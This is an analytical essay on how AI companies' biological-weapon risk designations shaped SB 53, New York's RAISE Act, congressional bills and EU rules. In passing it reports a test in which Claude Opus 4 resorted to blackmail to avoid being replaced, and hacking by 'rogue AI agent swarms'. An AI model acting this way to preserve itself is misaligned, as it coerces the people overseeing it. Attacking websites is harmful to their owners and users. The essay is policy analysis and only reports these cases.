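In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025, 26 days after Anthropic released Opus 4 and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, so it could cite only Anthropic's designation.

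Obsolete reported that Anthropic had called its decision a "precautionary and provisional action". Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the company added safeguards because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". The second "not" is a slip, because Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards *were* needed.

The next paragraph is more misleading. It states that Opus 4 "has demonstrated similar CBRN-related capabilities", such as helping users get dual-use biological knowledge and find nuclear-grade uranium. Anthropic did not describe its protections as a response to "demonstrated" capabilities until February 2026, and that was for a much stronger model. Neither example shows that a novice could build a weapon, because textbooks also contain dual-use knowledge and finding a seller of uranium is much easier than buying from one.

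Bommasani and colleagues were more accurate about OpenAI, quoting its April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". They also quoted Google's statement that it was "possible" that a later Gemini model would reach a critical level in hacking. They preserved the companies' hedges better when quoting than when paraphrasing.

Later accounts simplified the report further. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, TIME wrote that AI was on the cusp of "letting novices create biological threats", a much stronger claim than that AI could help them do so. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, quoted the report's statement that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps" in a September 2025 press release, the California State Senate's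 *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Readers could not tell from either account that Anthropic had described its own decision as provisional.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts from many countries, states that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The designation probably strengthened the California group's argument without changing what the group argued for. The group had published a draft in March 2025, two months before Anthropic released Opus 4. The group's final advice was to collect better evidence through disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and reports of harmful incidents. That advice is sound whether Opus 4 was dangerous or Anthropic could not tell whether it was.

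### State bills that shared the worry

SB 53 put much of this advice into law. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill twice without using a designation to argue that AI might help people make biological weapons.

The committee prepared its first analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Its main evidence on biology was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also described ways to make the pathogens and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The committee wrote that such tools could "at least in theory" let untrained people create deadly weapons.

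The committee's account of students using chatbots is weaker evidence than Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4. It mentions no comparison group working without chatbots, so it doesn't establish how much the chatbots added. Anthropic's trial had such a group, and Anthropic had published the results in the Opus 4 system card. The committee cited that card, but for a different experiment, in which the model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

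The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could have cited both companies' designations by September, but its second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still relied on the classroom exercise. Its staff did correct their account of the blackmail experiment. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", and in September that it "indicated an intent" to do so. They may have left the designations out because they kept an older text on biology. A preference for alarming stories does not explain the omission, since they were evidently willing to tone down a claim.

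The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety plans of large AI developers, also did not cite the designations. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced the bill in March 2025. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), released when the bill passed on 12 June, cited OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. Gounardes said that OpenAI's latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. He kept OpenAI's hedge, but the company had placed those models below High. Opus 4, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, would have been the more obvious example.

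On 31 July, two weeks after OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, the sponsors issued another statement, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025). They relied on remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", but did not mention that OpenAI had just applied its own rules for that danger to ChatGPT agent. A chief executive's warning is poorer evidence than a committee's decision under a safety framework, though it makes a better headline. Altman could give his warning without running a test or adding a safeguard.

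Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, most directly used a designation to argue for a law. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, written a week after the release of Opus 4, he called it the first model to "demonstrate a certain level of capability" related to biological weapons. His next sentence explained that Anthropic could not rule the capability out, which is a different claim and the only one of the two that matches what Anthropic had announced.

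Adler's argument does not depend much on the stronger claim. He expected other developers to match Opus 4 within months, some without Anthropic's precautions and some by publishing models that anyone could download. He therefore wanted the law to require testing and perhaps to set a minimum testing period. Such a period might have mattered for Opus 4 itself, which Anthropic released before it had determined whether the model needed ASL-3. Adler accepted that Anthropic might be wrong about the risk, because few people want to attack anyone and materials might be harder to get than knowledge, but he thought it unwise to rely on either.

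### Bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers first addressed synthetic DNA. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check what customers order and who they are. Clearly harmless material would be exempt. Many sellers already run these checks voluntarily.

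Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory. They also wanted sellers to keep records that investigators could use. Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter. Mint reports that dozens of scientists and security experts also signed, as did the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. According to the Hindustan Times, the signatories also included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta.

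The letter expresses the concern behind the designations, but in milder terms than its signatories had used elsewhere. It refers to "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", although Anthropic had by then been citing its models' demonstrated capabilities for four months. The future tense may have made the letter easier to sign for people who doubted that existing chatbots were dangerous.

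On 15 September OpenAI endorsed three more biology bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, the company said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The Web of Biological Data Act shares its name with a 2025 proposal by a congressional commission to give researchers easier access to biological data. Such access would help AI developers as well as biodefense, so the endorsement is poor evidence of how dangerous OpenAI considers its models.

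OpenAI also backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The provision would require leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators to assess the safety of their models.

By then hacking had given Congress a more immediate reason to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites as justification, and added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Senators can point to the victims and logs of a hacking incident, but for a biological designation they have only the company's account of its tests.

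These are the bills and the latest reported position of each:

| Bill | What it would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (Cotton and Klobuchar) | Make DNA sellers screen orders and customers | Congress had passed no screening law by early November |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Embed independent evaluators in leading AI companies, among other rules | No House vote planned before the November election |
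| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Require a shutdown switch that a person can activate | No House vote planned before the November election |
| The three biology bills OpenAI endorsed | Differs by bill | Before Congress in September |

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might soon introduce another AI safety bill, and they may have done so since. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

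### The officials who oppose new rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated in September that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump wrote in a social media post the next day that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, that strong regulation could bankrupt the industry, and that China would do nothing to slow its own AI.

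Both men were responding to a week of warnings from current and former AI company employees, mostly about AI destroying humanity. Their objection applies to costly limits on AI models in general, and neither addressed whether a chatbot can help a novice make a virus. An official could use the evidence to make a better case against rules on biological risk in particular. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. Nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack, and the companies with the best-known models had already added safeguards voluntarily.

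When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

Research in biology has since supported his second point. In August 2026, scientists from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. According to the Hindustan Times, a relatively lightweight model can do this. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it probably would not cover such a model. The companies' designations would not cover it either unless one of those companies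 developed it.

The evidence needed to justify a law also depends on what the law requires. Banning a model because its developer could not rule out a danger would be hard to justify if the developer's tests produce many false alarms. Requiring the developer to publish those tests is far less burdensome and would be worthwhile even if most designated models turned out to be harmless. The California committee made a similar point by quoting the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave too little time to act.

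### Why skeptics can support DNA screening

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Mint that compulsory screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". One reason is that screening would be useful even if chatbots were not dangerous. Anyone who plans to build a virus from synthetic DNA has to get the DNA, whether the instructions come from Claude, a textbook or a graduate course.

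People who disagree about AI can still agree on screening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological attack would cause $1 trillion of harm, and that screening would prevent one in five attacks at a cost of $100 million a year. A skeptic thinks the annual chance of an attack is 0.1% with or without AI. Someone more worried thinks AI raises it to 0.5%. Screening would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year by the skeptic's estimate and $1 billion by the other. Both amounts exceed the cost, so both people should support screening.

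Now suppose a rule on AI models would remove a fifth of the risk that AI adds. The more worried person values that at $800 million a year, while the skeptic values it at zero because he or she thinks AI adds no risk. Better evidence about the models could change the skeptic's mind about this rule, but the case for the first rule doesn't depend on it.

Screening also makes materials harder to get, which strengthens one of the physical obstacles that skeptics emphasize. The letter to Congress calls screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available".

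The politics are also easier because DNA sellers, not AI companies, would do most of the work, and sellers who already screen their orders would no longer lose business to competitors who do not. Mint infers from the joint letter that none of the AI companies expected to fall behind the others. For the same reason, signing it was an easy way for an AI company to appear responsible. Anthropic gave up much less by signing than by blocking biology questions in Claude Fable 5.

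No law on synthetic DNA orders can fully close the gaps in screening. The FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist who had worked at the Army's biodefense laboratory and did not need to buy synthetic DNA. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at several universities have warned that AI models can already design genetic sequences that evade screening software. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design fragments that both evaded the checks and assembled correctly, but later models may be able to.

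These gaps are one reason biosecurity specialists recommend several defenses at once. A strategy from the research organization RAND (2026) combines nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them, according to its lead author, Steph Guerra. She divides the dangers of AI into help with making weapons, help with evading controls such as DNA screening, and the design of weapons that do not exist in nature. The 2025 designations mainly concerned the first.

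### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

Newsom signed SB 53 into law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The law requires a company to explain why it is releasing a model it has designated, but does not prevent the release.

The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, test models against those thresholds and protect dangerous models. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

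The law defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The ways a model could contribute include giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. It therefore resembles the companies' own idea of uplift, but it sets no test for measuring uplift.

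These duties mostly matched what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, argued that it would stop rivals from weakening their safety commitments to gain an edge. Critics who suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit itself could cite the endorsement as evidence.

The law matters more for companies that say little. Before it, a developer that made no designation might simply not have tested. If a large developer now has to publish its results, the absence of a designation begins to resemble a clearance. In the earlier invented example, a reader who started at 10% would stay there if a company did no testing, but would fall to about 1% if a careful company tested a model and cleared it. A large developer also has to publish by the day of release, so it could no longer announce a model's dangerous capabilities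 afterward, as xAI did with Grok 4.

This improvement depends on how carefully a company tests, and SB 53 sets no standard for testing. A developer can choose an easy test or set its threshold so high that no model reaches it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose when a model crossed a capability threshold. The committee's summary of the September version does not list this as a separate duty, though a developer's honest summary of its test results should reveal that a model crossed the threshold.

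### False statements and weak penalties

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Exaggerating a danger could break this rule as easily as hiding one, so in principle it addresses the concerns of critics who think the companies promote fear and of those who think they play down risk.

The rule is hard to apply to a precautionary designation because "We could not rule it out" is a claim about what the company knew. A court could call it false only if the company had ruled the danger out or had never seriously tried to. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A flat claim that a model is safe, or that it can help a novice build a weapon, is easier to disprove. The law therefore gives companies another reason to keep hedging, which will make their hedges weaker evidence of real uncertainty.

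Under SB 53, a company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, whereas before it risked mainly its reputation. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lawyer might also advise it to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Anthropic's wording, "sufficiently far below" the threshold, would be much harder to enforce than a stated score.

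Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. At its August 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

The attorney general would first have to discover the violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way of checking compliance, and expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections could help, since a safety employee would know whether a published result left out an inconvenient test. But the final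 bill removed those protections from contractors, who may do some of that testing.

### What stays secret

Under SB 53, a developer can remove material from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic could probably still withhold the rubric for its planning trial, but it would have more trouble explaining why the maximum score had to be secret.

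Before the final vote, legislators also removed a requirement that companies publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Companies now send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, normally every three months, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model that outsiders cannot assess.

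The rules on theft are even narrower. The July version required a developer to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights. The final version counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A thief could run a designated model without its filters, and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Since ASL-3 is partly meant to prevent theft, the public would lose some of the most useful evidence about whether it works.

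### New York and the European Union

The legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Jack Clark of Anthropic had worried that the original bill might burden smaller companies, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*. Gounardes replied that it covered only the largest. In June he described the bill as applying to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

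In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, pointed out in August 2025 that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and dozens of others had agreed to follow the code. He took this as proof that companies could operate under rules like New York's. Their agreement is good evidence that the rules were practical, but it doesn't show how dangerous the models were.

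The three sets of rules differ most in who sees the results:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Safety protocols | Summaries where needed to manage the risk |
| Sent to officials | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Full framework and a detailed report on each model |
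| Outside check | Company says how far it used one | New state office assesses developers | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Wiener's office presented California's approach as more accountable because its disclosures are public, while Europe's fuller disclosures go privately to an agency. Private disclosure lets an agency see material that no company should post online, such as a dangerous protocol or a grading rubric. Public summaries let independent researchers notice mistakes, as Ho and Berg did when they found that Anthropic's fivefold limit probably could not be reached.

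European penalties are also much larger. A company can be fined for giving the European Commission misleading information, and for one with $65 billion in revenue the maximum would be nearly $2 billion. A statement to the Commission should therefore carry somewhat more weight than the same statement in a system card, if officials have the staff to check it.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audit requirement in response to objections from the bill's opponents. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York had also considered yearly audits.

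An audit of this kind would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol. That is useful, but a company could pass with poor tests. An auditor of Opus 4 might have confirmed that Anthropic ran its planning trial, compared the result with its limits and told the right executives, without asking whether a written plan predicts success in a laboratory.

The embedded evaluators in the FRONTIER Act could supply a different kind of evidence from system cards, which contain what a company decided to publish after seeing the results. Working inside the company, they could see which tests staff abandoned, whether staff got the best performance out of the model, and who disagreed with the final decision. They could also tell whether "we could not rule it out" followed a serious or a rushed attempt to rule it out, which outsiders cannot learn from the phrase alone.

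How much to trust these evaluators would depend on who chose and paid them, what they could see, whether they could publish a disagreement without the company's permission, and whether they could stay after an unwelcome finding. Even if they met these conditions, they would only be examining the tests a company ran. They would have little evidence about the physical obstacles to making a weapon unless the company or a government paid for laboratory trials with novices.

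### Government testing and the UK lab

Governments can add expertise that companies lack, including secret knowledge of past weapons programs. In the United States, the agency most likely to provide it is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before joining RAND, Guerra helped build the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. But as of September 2026, companies consulted federal officials about these risks voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for these risks.

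Many security specialists share his concern. In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Because the question covered both periods, the 70% includes people who think today's models add little to the risk. The experts' agreement helps explain why officials take the designations seriously, but it is not independent support for them, since the experts had presumably read the companies' warnings.

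Britain has done the most to fund new evidence. In autumn 2026 it set up the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and aims to give the lab access to its Gemini and specialized science models.

If OpenAI and Anthropic pay the full £200 million they have promised, on top of the government's £100 million, two-thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose models it may study. The developers' interests in the results can conflict. A finding of large uplift would support their past warnings but might lead to stricter rules, while a finding of no uplift would make their products easier to sell but make their designations look excessive. The lab also needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, which could give them influence even if they had no say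 over its budget.

The Active Site trial showed that company funding need not determine a study's result. The British lab could protect its independence by publishing its methods and success criteria before each trial and reporting the results whether or not the companies agree.
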